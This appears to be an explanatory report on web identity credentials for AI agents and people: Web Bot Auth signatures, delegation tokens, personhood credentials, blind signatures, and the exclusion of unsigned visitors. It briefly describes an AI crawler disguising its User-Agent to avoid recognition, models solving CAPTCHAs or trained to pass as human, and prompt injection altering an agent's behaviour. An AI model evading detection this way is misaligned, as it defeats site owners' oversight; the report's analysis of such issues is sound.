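# Exclusion effects when AI agents and humans must carry verifiable identity online

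## What it means to carry a verifiable identity online

Carrying a verifiable identity online means attaching to a web request a statement about its sender that the receiving website can check for itself. The statement can name a company ("company X runs this program") or nobody ("a real person sent this"). A digitally signed statement of this kind is called a credential. Browser makers, governments and the companies that carry web traffic are now designing credentials for both people and AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to search, fill in forms and buy things on someone's behalf.

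The web has mostly worked without verifiable identity. Anyone could write a browser or a crawler (a program that fetches pages in bulk), request a page from a site and receive a response. This openness allowed many kinds of software to flourish, but it gave site owners very little information for deciding whom to block.

### What a site knows about its visitors

When a program requests a page, the site's server receives an IP address, some technical details of the connection and usually a User-Agent header, a line of text in which the program gives its own name. *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), from Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for other people's websites, describes web clients as unauthenticated by default. A site owner therefore has to guess from the request whether the visitor is a person or a program. Most owners care more about whether the visitor is welcome. They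 may want to admit a search engine's crawler because it brings readers, but block a person who buys tickets to resell.

Sites used to rely heavily on IP addresses to separate people from bots, blocking any address that sent too many requests. But internet providers that are short of addresses now put many customers behind a single one, without the customers choosing it or knowing about it. *One IP address, many users*, by Giotsas and Fayed, puts the number at hundreds or even thousands of people per address. It found that the median share of automated-looking requests on Cloudflare's network was nearly the same for shared addresses (4.8%) as for others (4.7%), and that the mean was lower (7% against 13.1%). Sites nevertheless throttled the shared addresses three times as often. Cloudflare's own classifier decided which requests looked automated, so the comparison depends on its accuracy.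 Address sharing is most common in Africa and parts of Asia, and users there are also more likely to be blocked.

The User-Agent header is weaker still, since any program can put any text in it. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, put a unique tag in the web address of each test page so that they could trace every request to the AI service behind it, whatever name the program sent. OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs sent their own names. The program of xAI, the developer of Grok, sent the name of an ordinary Mac browser, and its requests came from over a thousand networks. Of 100 that the researchers checked by hand, only 38 came from hosting companies. A site owner could not have recognized xAI's requests as coming from an AI service by their name or network address.

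A site's robots.txt file lists what automated visitors may read, but the site needs other means to enforce it. Chen and colleagues saw only Anthropic's program request the file; OpenAI says the rules may not apply when a human has asked for the page. The test sites' files allowed everything, so the experiment showed which programs read the rules but couldn't test whether they would obey restrictions. A program that doesn't read the file is unlikely to follow it, however. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which crawlers complied less as the rules got stricter.

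CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that ask a visitor to pick out traffic lights or drag a slider, were supposed to separate people from programs directly. Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, gave ten kinds of interactive puzzle to eight AI models, all since superseded. The best solved 90%. When the researchers also checked whether the clicks and drags formed a plausible solving process, the best score fell to 45%, and the model that had led on plain puzzles scored about 24%. So a program that gets the answer right may still be detectable by how it solves the puzzle. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, similarly found that people and agents scored alike on two kinds of CAPTCHA but clicked differently. (Three of the four authors work at a company named Proof of Human.) They also found that a model trained on millions of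 human choices passed as human in 44% of runs on three psychological tasks, compared with at most 20% for ordinary models, which suggests that developers can train away the remaining gap. An attacker may not need AI at all, since paid human solvers charge as little as $0.50 per 1,000 puzzles, according to *NGCaptcha* (2025).

Many sites refuse visitors when in doubt. Mozilla's *PACT* (2026), from the maker of the Firefox browser, describes sites that block both wanted and unwanted visitors because they cannot tell them apart. Mozilla reports that people who browse in a private window or through a VPN (a service that hides the user's address) already meet registration walls, block pages and endless CAPTCHAs. Credentials are an attempt to give such visitors better evidence that they are wanted.

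### Signatures, issuers and holders

Most of the schemes use public-key signatures. The signer's software creates two linked keys, a private key *sk* that it keeps secret and a public key *pk* that anyone may have. Signing a message *m* produces a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone can compute Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which returns yes or no. If one character of *m* changes, the answer is no. In a sound scheme, nobody without *sk* can feasibly produce a signature that passes.

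According to the *Glossary* in the digital identity guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, digital signatures provide authenticity, integrity and non-repudiation (support for holding signers to what they signed), but not confidentiality or protection against replay. Anyone can read a signed message, and a thief who records one can send it again. Sites usually prevent replay with a challenge, a value never used before that the visitor must sign.

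A public key doesn't show who holds it, so somebody has to vouch for the connection. This is called attestation, and the party that checks applicants and gives out credentials is called the issuer. *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.1* (Alkhraishi, Andrieu et al., 2026), a draft note of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), gives the example of a university that signs a statement that Pat is an alumnus. Pat, the holder, keeps the statement in a digital wallet and shows it to an employer, who checks the signature. On the web, the site does this check. A thief could copy the statement, so the university can include Pat's public key in it. The employer can then ask Pat to sign a challenge with the matching private key.

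The check establishes who issued the statement and that nobody has altered it since. The statement's accuracy still depends on how well the university keeps its records, and it only helps Pat if the employer recognises the university. A site that accepts credentials therefore judges a few issuers instead of many individual visitors, and each judgement affects more people.

### Who is this, and what may it do?

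Authentication establishes who a person or agent is. NIST defines it as proof that someone possesses and controls a key, password or similar item bound to an account. Authorisation is the decision to grant access, which determines what that person or agent may do. People often confuse the two, and much of the optimism about signed agents depends on that confusion.

Web Bot Auth, the main effort to have agents sign their requests, covers only authentication. The *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* group belongs to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the Internet's core technical standards. The group's charter excludes the end user, the intentions and reputation of bots, and ways of spotting bots that do not take part. A site that verifies a signature knows whose program sent the request but must still decide what to let it do. That decision is harder with AI agents than with older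 software. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that the same model can produce different outputs from the same inputs, so proof of what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do.

Authorisation can also work without a name. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), an individual's IETF draft and not an agreed standard, describes a scheme in which an issuer endorses a set of bots, such as those whose operators have promised good behaviour. The site learns that the visitor belongs to the set, but not which bot it is or who runs it.

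### Six things a credential can attest

Suppose Ana asks an AI assistant to book her the 8.15 train to Lyon for under €60. A company, Acme, runs the assistant in a data centre. Acme is usually called the operator and Ana the principal, the person the agent acts for. The railway might ask for any of six things on its website.

| What the credential attests | The railway's question | Who could vouch |
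|---|---|---|
| The operator | Which company runs this software? | Acme, by signing with its own key |
| The individual agent | Which copy is this, and with what settings? | Acme or its hosting platform |
| The principal | Whose purchase is this, and did she approve it? | Ana, through a service where she logs in |
| Personhood | Is there a real person behind this, counted once? | A government or another body that checks people |
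| The device | Does this phone or laptop run approved software? | The maker of the hardware or operating system |
| An existing relationship | Does somebody already know this customer? | An email host, a VPN provider, the railway itself |

A yes in one row does not determine the answer in any other. From Acme's signature, the railway can learn whom to complain to if the traffic gets out of hand. Some large operators already accept being identifiable in this way. OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business sign requests from their platforms, according to Cloudflare. The signature does not identify Ana, and it may not identify a particular agent either, since one configuration can run as thousands of simultaneous copies, as Otsuka and colleagues note. They also distinguish the trained model from the configured agent, because an attacker who slips a hostile instruction into the agent's prompt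 can change its behaviour without changing the model.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) splits the question about the principal into identity binding, which establishes who acts for whom, and delegation, which limits how much authority passes to the agent. At present, agents often skip both by impersonating the user. The assistant operates the website as if it were Ana, so the railway sees only Ana. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends an access token that identifies both the user who delegated and the agent that acts. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) asks for separate proofs that the visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human, and that it has permission for this particular action.

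Payment systems already handle the user's consent and the agent's identity separately. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol expresses the user's consent as a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction (here, the 8.15 for under €60), and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates the agent to the merchant. A merchant that recognised the agent would still not know whether Ana had agreed to the fare.

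*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) defines a personhood credential as proof that the holder is a real person, without revealing who, from an issuer that gives each person at most one. If the railway limits a cheap fare to two tickets per customer, such a credential makes it much harder for a tout to pose as five hundred customers, a trick known as a Sybil attack. It does not show that the tout intends to travel. The same tout could pass device attestation by using many new phones, while Ana's assistant, which runs in a data centre, has no phone to present.

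The last row, PACT (Private Access Control Tokens), is the least familiar. Cloudflare announced the scheme in June 2026 with Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Shopify. Its drafts call the issuer an anchor, which Belshaw's *Securing Verifiable Credentials for a world of agentic AI* explains as an organisation that already has a real relationship with the user, such as a VPN provider or an email host. The railway would learn that somebody has an account in good standing somewhere. That may well be enough for selling a train ticket, but it would be far too little for opening a bank account.

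### Where legitimate visitors drop out

An unsigned actor is any person, agent or program that presents no accepted credential, for whatever reason. Exclusion occurs when legitimate unsigned actors lose access or get worse access as a result. *Preventing Abuse of Digital Credentials* (2025), a finding by the W3C's Technical Architecture Group, calls it "unacceptable" to deny a person service for being either unable or unwilling to present a credential. When measuring exclusion, though, it helps to identify the point at which someone dropped out, because the remedies differ.

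Some people are not eligible for a credential from any issuer the site accepts. The W3C TAG gives the example of a migrant or refugee who cannot obtain credentials from their country of origin, or does not feel safe using them. A partial remedy is what NIST calls an applicant reference, a person who can vouch for an applicant who is, for example, homeless. Other people are eligible but have not enrolled, or have enrolled but own no suitable device. Cloudflare warns that limiting tokens to devices with attestation would shut out people with older devices. Finally, a check can wrongly refuse people who have done everything asked of them. Sites that block by IP address make similar mistakes, and *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) observes that wrongly blocked clients have little recourse because they do not know why the site blocked them or what to do about it.

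The losses compound. Take an illustrative population, with figures chosen for the arithmetic and drawn from no study, in which 97% are eligible, 90% of those enrol, 95% of those have a working device and the site accepts 99% of those:

0.97 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.82

Of 1,000 people, 970 are eligible, 873 enrol, 829 can use what they enrolled for and 821 get in. The other 179, about 18%, are excluded, only 8 of them at the last step. A supplier can truthfully advertise 99% acceptance because that figure leaves out the 171 people excluded earlier.

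The rates can be multiplied because each applies only to people who passed the previous step. Published figures are often shares of the whole population instead, and then the result depends on how much the excluded groups overlap, since people without papers may also lack phones. If the same four percentages were shares of the whole population, the share getting in could be anywhere from 81% (nobody has two problems) to 90% (everyone with another problem is also unenrolled).

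This sum does not account well for people who decline on principle or for legitimate programs with no person or company to vouch for them. People who decline by never applying are counted among the unenrolled, where they cannot be told apart from people who found the form too hard. Those who hold a valid credential but will not show it to a particular site appear in none of the four rates. Among programs, the blog ai.rud.is (2026) lists internet measurement, security research, archival crawling and RSS readers (programs that collect new articles from many sites) as traffic with no relationship to any issuer. Nottingham records a related worry that a standard way for bots to authenticate might lead to every bot having to do so, which would make new bots harder to introduce. Some participants in that debate think the volume of AI traffic justifies the shift of power towards sites.

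The severity of the harm depends on what the site does next. The 179 might have to solve an extra puzzle, get a slower connection or be refused access. The W3C TAG suggests an odd but sensible remedy, which is to make valid credentials fail on purpose some of the time so that sites have to keep another way in.

### Three questions

Cloudflare describes a trilemma in which access to the web can have only two of three properties: decentralisation, anonymity and accountability. Accountability is the ability to trace harm to a responsible party and then stop, sanction or obtain redress from that party. Because the web is decentralised and anonymous by default, making it accountable means giving up decentralisation or anonymity.

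Four kinds of evidence can help show what happens to people and agents without a credential once most others have one. Formal models can show when a site would start to treat the lack of a credential as a bad sign in itself. Measurements of live traffic show who signs requests today and whom sites block, but server logs leave out anyone who gave up before reaching the site. Surveys and interviews can reach those people. Studies that compare the periods before and after earlier identity rules were introduced come closest to showing an effect, though most of those rules predate AI agents.

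Protocol documents set out which roles a design permits, but they are poor guides to who will fill those roles and control the issuing of credentials. Case studies of institutions that already grant and refuse credentials are better evidence, though it is uncertain how closely one institution resembles another.

Experiments and incident records can both help show whether identity makes the misuse of AI easier to trace, stop or punish. Experiments can test whether an identity check withstands a determined attacker. Incident records can show whether anyone used an identity to find the party responsible for real harm and then acted on it, but they don't include attacks that a credential deterred.

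## Protocol documents: how agents sign their traffic

A protocol specification tells programmers how computer systems should exchange messages. In it, MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD marks strong advice, and MAY marks a free choice. A specification is therefore good evidence of what a design makes possible and who gets to decide what, but weaker evidence of how people will use the design. Programmers ignore requirements, companies add their own rules, and an option marked MAY can become mandatory.

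*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the working-group version of Web Bot Auth, the IETF's scheme for signing agent traffic. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which checks signatures for the sites it protects, and Major works at Google, which runs agents that sign some of their requests.

### How the draft reached the IETF

*Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare published its proposal in May 2025 and added signatures to its verified bots programme that July. On the same day in July, Cloudflare began a trial of charging crawlers for access, which only works if the site can identify the crawler.

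The IETF first chartered a working group on the subject in October 2025. The group missed its first milestone, which was to submit an authentication standard for approval by the end of April 2026. On 1 September 2026 it adopted Meunier and Major's text as version 00 of a working-group document. The group has thereby agreed to develop the text, but the IETF has not approved it. This version expires on 5 March 2027 unless a newer one replaces it. Agents and sites have already used the protocol for more than a year, and some agents still send an older header format that the draft no longer allows signers to use.

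Gatekeeping was a concern from the start. An early *DRAFT Charter* for the group warned against new "choke points" around the identity of programs other than browsers. The charter that the IETF approved has a vaguer instruction to avoid "architectural bottlenecks". Noble (2026), writing on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, has since defended automated access to public information in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*.

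The IETF's original *Web Bot Auth* proposal left most "agentic" uses out of scope because they were more uncertain and complex than the urgent cases. This helps explain why the design suits a single company's crawler better than an assistant acting for an individual user.

### One signed request, line by line

Ana's assistant, which Acme runs in a data centre, is now looking up the 8.15 to Lyon. Before the assistant sends anything, Acme generates a key pair. It keeps the private key and lists the public key in a key directory. This is a short file that Acme serves over an encrypted connection at a reserved path on its domain, acme.example. Acme does not have to contact the railway in advance, because each request includes the directory's address.

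The request might look like this, with descriptions in angle brackets in place of the long values:

```
GET /trains/lyon?depart=0815 HTTP/1.1
Host: rail.example
Signature-Agent: sig="<HTTPS address of acme.example>"
Signature-Input: sig=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
                      "signature-agent";key="sig");
                 created=1796083200;
                 expires=1796083260;
                 keyid="<fingerprint of Acme's public key>";
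                 tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:<the signature>:
```

The first two lines are an ordinary request for a page on the railway's site. The remaining lines make up the three headers that Web Bot Auth adds.

Signature-Agent gives the address that leads to Acme's key directory. Signature-Input begins with a list of the parts of the request that Acme signed: the method (GET), the domain, the path and the Signature-Agent header itself. Four required parameters follow. The two times, given in seconds since the start of 1970, make this signature valid for one minute from midnight UTC on 1 December 2026. The keyid is a fingerprint of the public key, and it identifies the right key if the directory lists several. The tag prevents a signature made for another purpose from being accepted here. Signature contains the signature *s*.

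To make *s*, Acme's software writes out everything it is signing as a block of text:

```
"@method": GET
"@authority": rail.example
"@path": /trains/lyon
"signature-agent";key="sig": "<HTTPS address of acme.example>"
"@signature-params": <the list and parameters from Signature-Input>
```

This text is the message *m* in *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*). The railway rebuilds *m* from the request it receives, so Acme does not send it separately. If any signed part of the request has changed, the signature check fails.

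The railway, or a company such as Cloudflare that stands in front of its site, then does the following:

1. It reads the three headers. It may reject the request if they are malformed, and may ignore any signature with the wrong tag.
2. It looks in its own store for a key with this fingerprint that it has already found at this address. If it has none, it can fetch Acme's directory. It must not follow a redirect to some other address.
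3. It rebuilds *m*, computes Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*) and checks the times.
4. It records the request as verified, as invalid (the signature or the times fail) or as unverified (it could not obtain the key).

The second step is unsafe if the railway stores keys by fingerprint alone. A fraudster could publish a key at his own address and send one honest request, which would lead the railway to store the key. He could then sign a second request with the same key but put Acme's address in the Signature-Agent header. The railway would find the fingerprint in its store, accept the signature, and blame Acme for the request. Acme could not notice or prevent this, because the railway would never fetch Acme's directory. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to look up the address and the key together.

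They also advise sites to keep "unverified" separate from "invalid". If Acme's directory is offline, the railway has learned nothing about whether the request is genuine.

### What a valid signature proves

A verified request proves that someone who holds a key published at Acme's address signed the listed parts. Meunier and Major state that it does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anybody authorised the request. Companies that sell agent services have been less careful. Browserbase, which provides web browsers for AI applications, announced that Web Bot Auth would let it "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents. But a site that receives a request from one of these agents still has only Browserbase's word, which is only as reliable as Browserbase's checks on its customers.

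The signature does not show that a language model is involved either. Meunier and Major define an agent broadly enough to include curl, a common command-line tool for fetching pages. A twenty-line script can sign its requests exactly as Ana's assistant does, and an assistant built on a language model can send requests unsigned. A site therefore cannot rely on the signature alone to apply special rules to AI.

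The address may also cover many customers. Rijo reports that Amazon's agent platform signs browser traffic with one key for the whole service and plans to add separate keys for each customer. If Acme rented browsers from Amazon today, the railway would see the same Amazon signature on requests from Acme and from other customers. Blocking that signature because of one customer would block the others too, much as blocking a shared IP address does.

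An operator can also abandon its address and set up another, which limits the protocol's value for accountability. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. Acme has customers and a reputation attached to its domain, so it has a strong reason to avoid having acme.example blocked, but a fraudster can buy a new domain for a few dollars. The signature still makes it much harder for the fraudster to pose as Acme.

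Meunier and Major warn sites not to infer from a missing signature that the sender is automated, human or evading anything. They add that the protocol gives sites no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently. But the protocol also lets a site answer an unsigned request with "403 Forbidden" and a demand for a signature. The decision is entirely the site's, so the warning protects unsigned actors only where site owners choose to follow it.

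### Replay, new keys and stolen keys

Anyone who copies a signed request can resend it until the signature expires. Encryption hides the request from most outsiders, but not from proxies that handle it along the way. The possible damage depends on how much of the request Acme signed. The draft requires a signature to cover only the site's domain and the Signature-Agent header. A thief could attach such a signature to a request for any page on the railway's site, with any content.

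Acme's signature above is narrower, since it covers the method and the path. It does not cover "depart=0815", because the text after the question mark is not part of the path, so a thief could reuse the signature to look up a different train. Acme could sign the full address instead, but then the check would fail whenever a proxy reordered the text after the question mark.

Purchases carry a bigger risk because order details usually travel in the body of a request, which the signature covers only if Acme adds and signs a digest (a short fingerprint of the content). Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages. Without the digest, someone could change the fare in Ana's order and the signature would still pass verification.

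An expiry time limits how long a thief can use a stolen signature. The draft recommends no more than 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to Rijo, because it does not check for reused nonces (values that a signer should use only once). A site can demand a nonce and refuse any it has seen before, but all its servers must then share a record of used nonces. The draft lets each site decide whether to do this.

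To replace a key, Acme adds the new one to its directory, leaves the old one there for a while and then removes it. Sites recognise Acme throughout because they identify it by its address, not its key.

A stolen key is harder to deal with because the draft provides no way to revoke it, that is, to tell sites at once that it is no longer valid. Acme can only remove the key from its directory and wait for sites to fetch the new version. The draft's sample directory lets sites keep a copy for 86,400 seconds, or one day. If the railway fetched the directory at 11.59 and Acme removed the key at noon, a thief could keep signing as Acme until 11.59 the next day.

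Meunier and Major call short signature lifetimes the only remedy that works faster. It is hard to see how they help in this case, though. A short lifetime limits the use of a stolen signature, but a thief with the key can make fresh signatures. Acme would do better to shorten the time for which sites may keep the directory, at the cost of more frequent fetches. Even that might fail if the thief could also knock the directory offline, because the draft forbids sites to discard a stored key merely because they cannot reach the directory. (Without that rule, an ordinary outage at Acme would cancel all its keys.)

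### Who can sign without help

Any operator can sign its traffic without permission. It needs a key pair, some software and an encrypted web address to serve the key file from. This is trivial for a large company, but smaller operators face different obstacles.

A hobbyist who runs an agent on a laptop may not own a domain. The draft accepts a key file at any encrypted address, so a page on somebody else's server can be enough. But the agent is then identified by a page, and the draft requires a domain for some uses, such as matching a crawler to its name in robots.txt. Privacy is a bigger problem. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one individual exposes personal information and lets sites track that person. They suggest keys that represent a company, a role or a program, but a key for a hobbyist's program still largely identifies the hobbyist. They say that agents that are not meant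 to identify themselves should use another protocol, and Anonymous Bot Authentication is one attempt to provide it.

A university crawler is in a much better position because the university has a stable domain and usually wants site owners to know who is visiting. The researcher only has to persuade whoever runs the web server to publish the key file at the reserved path, or put it on a laboratory page instead.

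The design works worst for an open-source tool with thousands of separate users, because even a harmless one has no good way to sign. If its developers include one private key in the download, anyone can extract it and sign as the tool, and the draft warns against sharing a key between unrelated agents. If they run a server that signs for everyone, they have to pay for it, and sites will hold them responsible for strangers' traffic. If each user publishes a key, sites see thousands of unfamiliar addresses, and each user has the same privacy problem as the hobbyist.

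A site also has to recognise the signer. According to Agent Community, Cloudflare requires operators to apply, meet its policy and generate enough traffic before it lists them. One person's agent is unlikely to generate much traffic. A companion draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a standard "card" of information about each signer and a format for lists of signers. Such lists could help newcomers become known, but whoever keeps a popular list would gain some power over who gets noticed.

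### Adding the user's authority

Web Bot Auth does not cover delegation, even when a request carries several signatures. Meunier and Major give the example of Alice, whose agent uses a browser on another company's server. The agent signs the request, and the remote browser then signs both the request and the agent's signature. The site can verify that the browser forwarded something the agent had signed. It cannot conclude that the agent authorised the browser to act for it. (The example also omits the expiry times that the draft requires, a reminder that the text is unfinished.)

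*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes filling this gap by extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind "log in with" buttons. The proposal uses three signed tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the delegation token connects the two and sets limits. In Ana's case, her login provider would vouch for her, the agent token would describe Acme's assistant, and the delegation token would allow it to buy one ticket to Lyon today for under €60. The railway could then refuse a request for two tickets even though both Ana and the assistant were genuine.

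People rarely give instructions in that form, so South and colleagues also propose translating ordinary language into precise permissions that others can audit. If Ana says "get me there cheaply" and the software turns that into a limit of €200, the tokens will prove that she authorised a €200 ticket, whether or not she meant to spend that much.

The IETF has not settled on a method. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that identifying agents came up at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in the groups that work on OAuth and on the identity of software services, and in a separate session on tracing delegation. Flanagan notes that most of the problems are decades old, and asks why anyone wants to identify agents and what identifying them means for the people they act for.

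### Identifying the individual AI system

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, are more concerned with what happens when an agent goes wrong. They propose giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier with attached information that others can look up. A site might check whether the system has a safety certificate. After an incident, an investigator could find out whom to investigate, or whom to contact to shut the system down. They compare this to aviation, where an identifier picks out one particular Boeing 747 as well as the type of aircraft.

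Identifying each copy of the agent would be far more precise than Acme's signature, but it can also identify the user, since a session often belongs to one person. Meunier and Major advise signers to avoid long-lived unique key identifiers for a similar reason. A single-session identifier would reduce tracking, but investigators would then need Acme's records to connect the session to Ana.

The proposal relies on deployers, the companies or people who make an AI system available. Chan and colleagues argue that demand from other parties could give deployers a reason to adopt identifiers. That is plausible for a company like Acme, but a criminal who runs a freely downloadable model has no such reason and might prefer a false identifier to none.

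### One user behind a shared agent

The railway may have the simpler problem of blocking one abusive Acme user without blocking the others. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes agents as intermediaries that hide the user from the site. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) reports on the post, which appeared on 5 November. The post lists 14 problems that agents cause for sites and sets out a four-level scale of user identity. It also argues that users and sites should keep the same business relationship and security responsibilities when an agent comes between them.

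Cloudflare announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to take this work to standards bodies but did not name its members. The post deals mainly with agents hosted on remote servers and treats local agents separately. If the coalition's standards have the same focus, they will suit Acme before they suit the hobbyist with a laptop.

In the meantime, Cloudflare offers sites a Hashed User ID, which lets them act against a single account behind a shared agent. Lee's *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection* describes a feature of the same name, presumably this one. When someone logs in, Cloudflare uses a cryptographic function to turn the username into an unreadable string. The same username on the same site always produces the same string, so the railway can block one account even if its IP address keeps changing. Because the string is specific to the site's domain, the railway and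 an airline cannot match their customers by comparing strings. Lee adds that Cloudflare does not store the username as part of the service.

The Hashed User ID requires nothing from Acme and is not a credential. It works only if the assistant logs in with Ana's username, which is the kind of impersonation that delegation tokens are meant to replace. It identifies an account, not a person, so someone with five usernames has five IDs. The site has to switch it on, and according to Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection (Early Access)*, only customers who pay for the company's enterprise bot management can do so.

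### Signatures for payments

Card networks have built on Web Bot Auth because merchants need to distinguish shopping agents from fraudsters' bots before accepting orders. Cloudflare announced in October 2025 that it had developed the Trusted Agent Protocol with Visa. Rijo reports that Mastercard's Agent Pay is also built on Web Bot Auth and that the technology was later used for the first card payment by an agent in the Netherlands.

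The railway can use the same kind of signature check for a crawler and for a paying agent. It still needs separate evidence of Ana's consent, such as the signed mandate in Google's protocol.

Publishing a key is free, but a payment also needs a card account and a network willing to process it. The other schemes above the operator's signature have their own requirements:

| What the site wants to identify | A hobbyist's local agent | A university crawler | An open-source tool with thousands of users |
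|---|---|---|---|
| A user's delegation to an agent | Needs a login provider that supports it and a token for the agent | Usually has no individual user to name | Each user can delegate, but someone must vouch for each agent |
| An individual AI system | The hobbyist can issue an ID, but the site has only the hobbyist's word | The university can issue one if the crawler uses AI | No single deployer keeps records for every copy |
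| An account, by Hashed User ID | Available unaided to anyone who can log in, if the site uses the feature | Unavailable unless it logs in | Available to each user who can log in |
| A card-paying agent | Needs a payment provider's cooperation | Seldom relevant, as it buys nothing | Each user or a shared host needs a payment provider |

Someone who cannot meet these requirements may be able to rent an agent or browser from a platform that can. They would then get a recognised signature without having to publish a key. But the signature would belong to the platform, and they would lose it if they left or were removed.

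## Protocol documents: how people prove they are human

Web Bot Auth suits operators that do not mind sites recognising them on every visit, but most people do mind, because a personal key would let sites track them. Credentials for people are therefore designed to show a site that a real person is visiting, and sometimes whether that person has visited before, without revealing who the person is. Many of these schemes exist only as proposals.

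### One credential per person per issuer

Adler and colleagues set two requirements for a personhood credential. First, each issuer must give each person at most one credential, and back this limit with an expiry date or regular checks that the holder has not changed. Second, the credential must provide unlinkable pseudonymity, which means that the holder uses a different pseudonym at each site and nobody can connect the pseudonyms, even if the sites and the issuer pool their records.

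The proposal rests on two assumptions that Adler and colleagues made in 2024, that AI systems cannot pass as people offline and that they cannot break the best cryptography. An issuer therefore has to tie enrolment to an offline event, which may have happened years earlier, as when Ana collected her passport. The second assumption holds only while certain mathematical problems stay hard to solve. Even if both assumptions hold, the credential does not show that a person is at the keyboard. Ana could use it to open an account and then hand the account to her assistant. Adler and colleagues accept this because she could hand over only one account, not five hundred.

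The limit applies per issuer because a single issuer would have too much power. Anyone who distrusted it would have to use it anyway or go without a credential. Several issuers give people a choice, but also let them collect several credentials. If the railway accepts three issuers and sells two tickets per credential, a determined tout can buy six. Adler and colleagues consider a small multiple like this an acceptable tradeoff, since it is far more tolerable than a hundred.

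They acknowledge that some people might lose out, citing an estimate that about 850 million people have no official identity document. Like the W3C TAG, they single out refugees. They also say frequent checks would frustrate people who are less comfortable with technology, including many older adults. They think exclusion is less likely if sites ask for the credential only for extra features and leave the basic service open.

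The paper warns about the power of both issuers and sites. Issuers may choose which sites to serve, and sites may choose which issuers to accept, for reasons unrelated to users' interests. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. A site that can stop banned users from opening new accounts can also use that power to enforce bad rules, and people who broke a rule by accident can no longer start again. The paper recommends audits, transparency and democratic oversight, but the cryptography doesn't enforce any of them.

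Privacy protections can cause exclusion. Suppose the issuer records that Ana's passport has been used but, to protect her, not which credential it produced. If she loses her phone, the issuer cannot tell which credential to cancel, and if it gives her a new one, she may end up with two. Adler and colleagues suggest short expiry dates, so that she waits a little while, with no credential to show, and then renews as usual.

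### How an issuer signs what it cannot read

With an ordinary signature, the issuer could keep a copy of everything it signed and recognise it later. A blind signature prevents this. The holder disguises a message, the issuer signs the disguised version, and the holder removes the disguise, leaving a valid signature on the original.

In a toy version, the issuer publishes *n* = 33 and *e* = 3 and keeps *d* = 7 secret. All results are remainders after division by 33. The issuer signs a message by raising it to the power 7, and anyone can check the signature by cubing it and comparing the result with the message.

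1. Ana's browser picks the message 5 and a secret blinding factor, 2. It computes 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7, and sends 7 to the issuer.
2. The issuer checks that Ana is eligible and computes 7⁷ = 823,543, which leaves 28. It returns 28.
3. The browser divides by the blinding factor and gets 14. (Where a number does not divide evenly, the browser multiplies by the inverse of the factor, here 17, which gives the same answer.)
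4. The railway receives the message 5 with the signature 14. It computes 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5, so the signature is valid.

The division works because the issuer chose *e* and *d* so that cubing a number and then raising the result to the power 7 gives the original number. The blinding factor went in as 2³, so it comes out of the issuer's calculation as 2.

The issuer saw 7 and 28, and the railway saw 5 and 14. Pooling their records would not help them match the two pairs, because the message 2 with a blinding factor of 26 would also have reached the issuer as 7. Every message that shares no factor with 33 has some blinding factor that produces 7, so the issuer's records fit all of them equally well.

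Anyone can split 33 into 3 × 11 and work out *d*, so real issuers use numbers of about 600 digits. They also require the message to have a special format, because otherwise a forger could pick any number as the signature, cube it, and present the result as the message.

### Tokens, nullifiers and repeat visits

Privacy Pass, an IETF standard, turns blind signatures into tokens for the web. In the usual version, described in Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025), the browser chooses a random 32-byte string *k* and gets a blind signature *σ* on it. The pair (*k*, *σ*) is the token. A site accepts the token if the signature is valid and the site has not received *k* before. The token shows that an issuer vouched for the holder, but it is anonymous because it cannot be linked to the moment of issue.

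Tokens can limit how much each person does. For example, an AI platform could let each user draw 100 an hour. But Cloudflare points out that the only way to cancel an issued token is to retire the issuer's key, which cancels everyone else's tokens too. If a user starts an attack with the first token, the site can block that request but will still accept the other 99. The user also cannot safely spend one token at two sites, since both would see the same *k*.

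A site that wants to limit each person to one account needs to notice when the same person comes back. A nullifier makes this possible:

nullifier = *F*(holder's secret, site, period)

*F* is a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. For the railway in December, Ana's software always produces the same value. It produces an unrelated value for an airline, and another for the railway in January. If Ana tries to claim a new customer's discount twice in December, the railway sees the same nullifier twice and refuses, but it cannot work back to her secret. (Cloudflare also uses "nullifier" for the random *k* in a token, which shows only that somebody has spent that token.)

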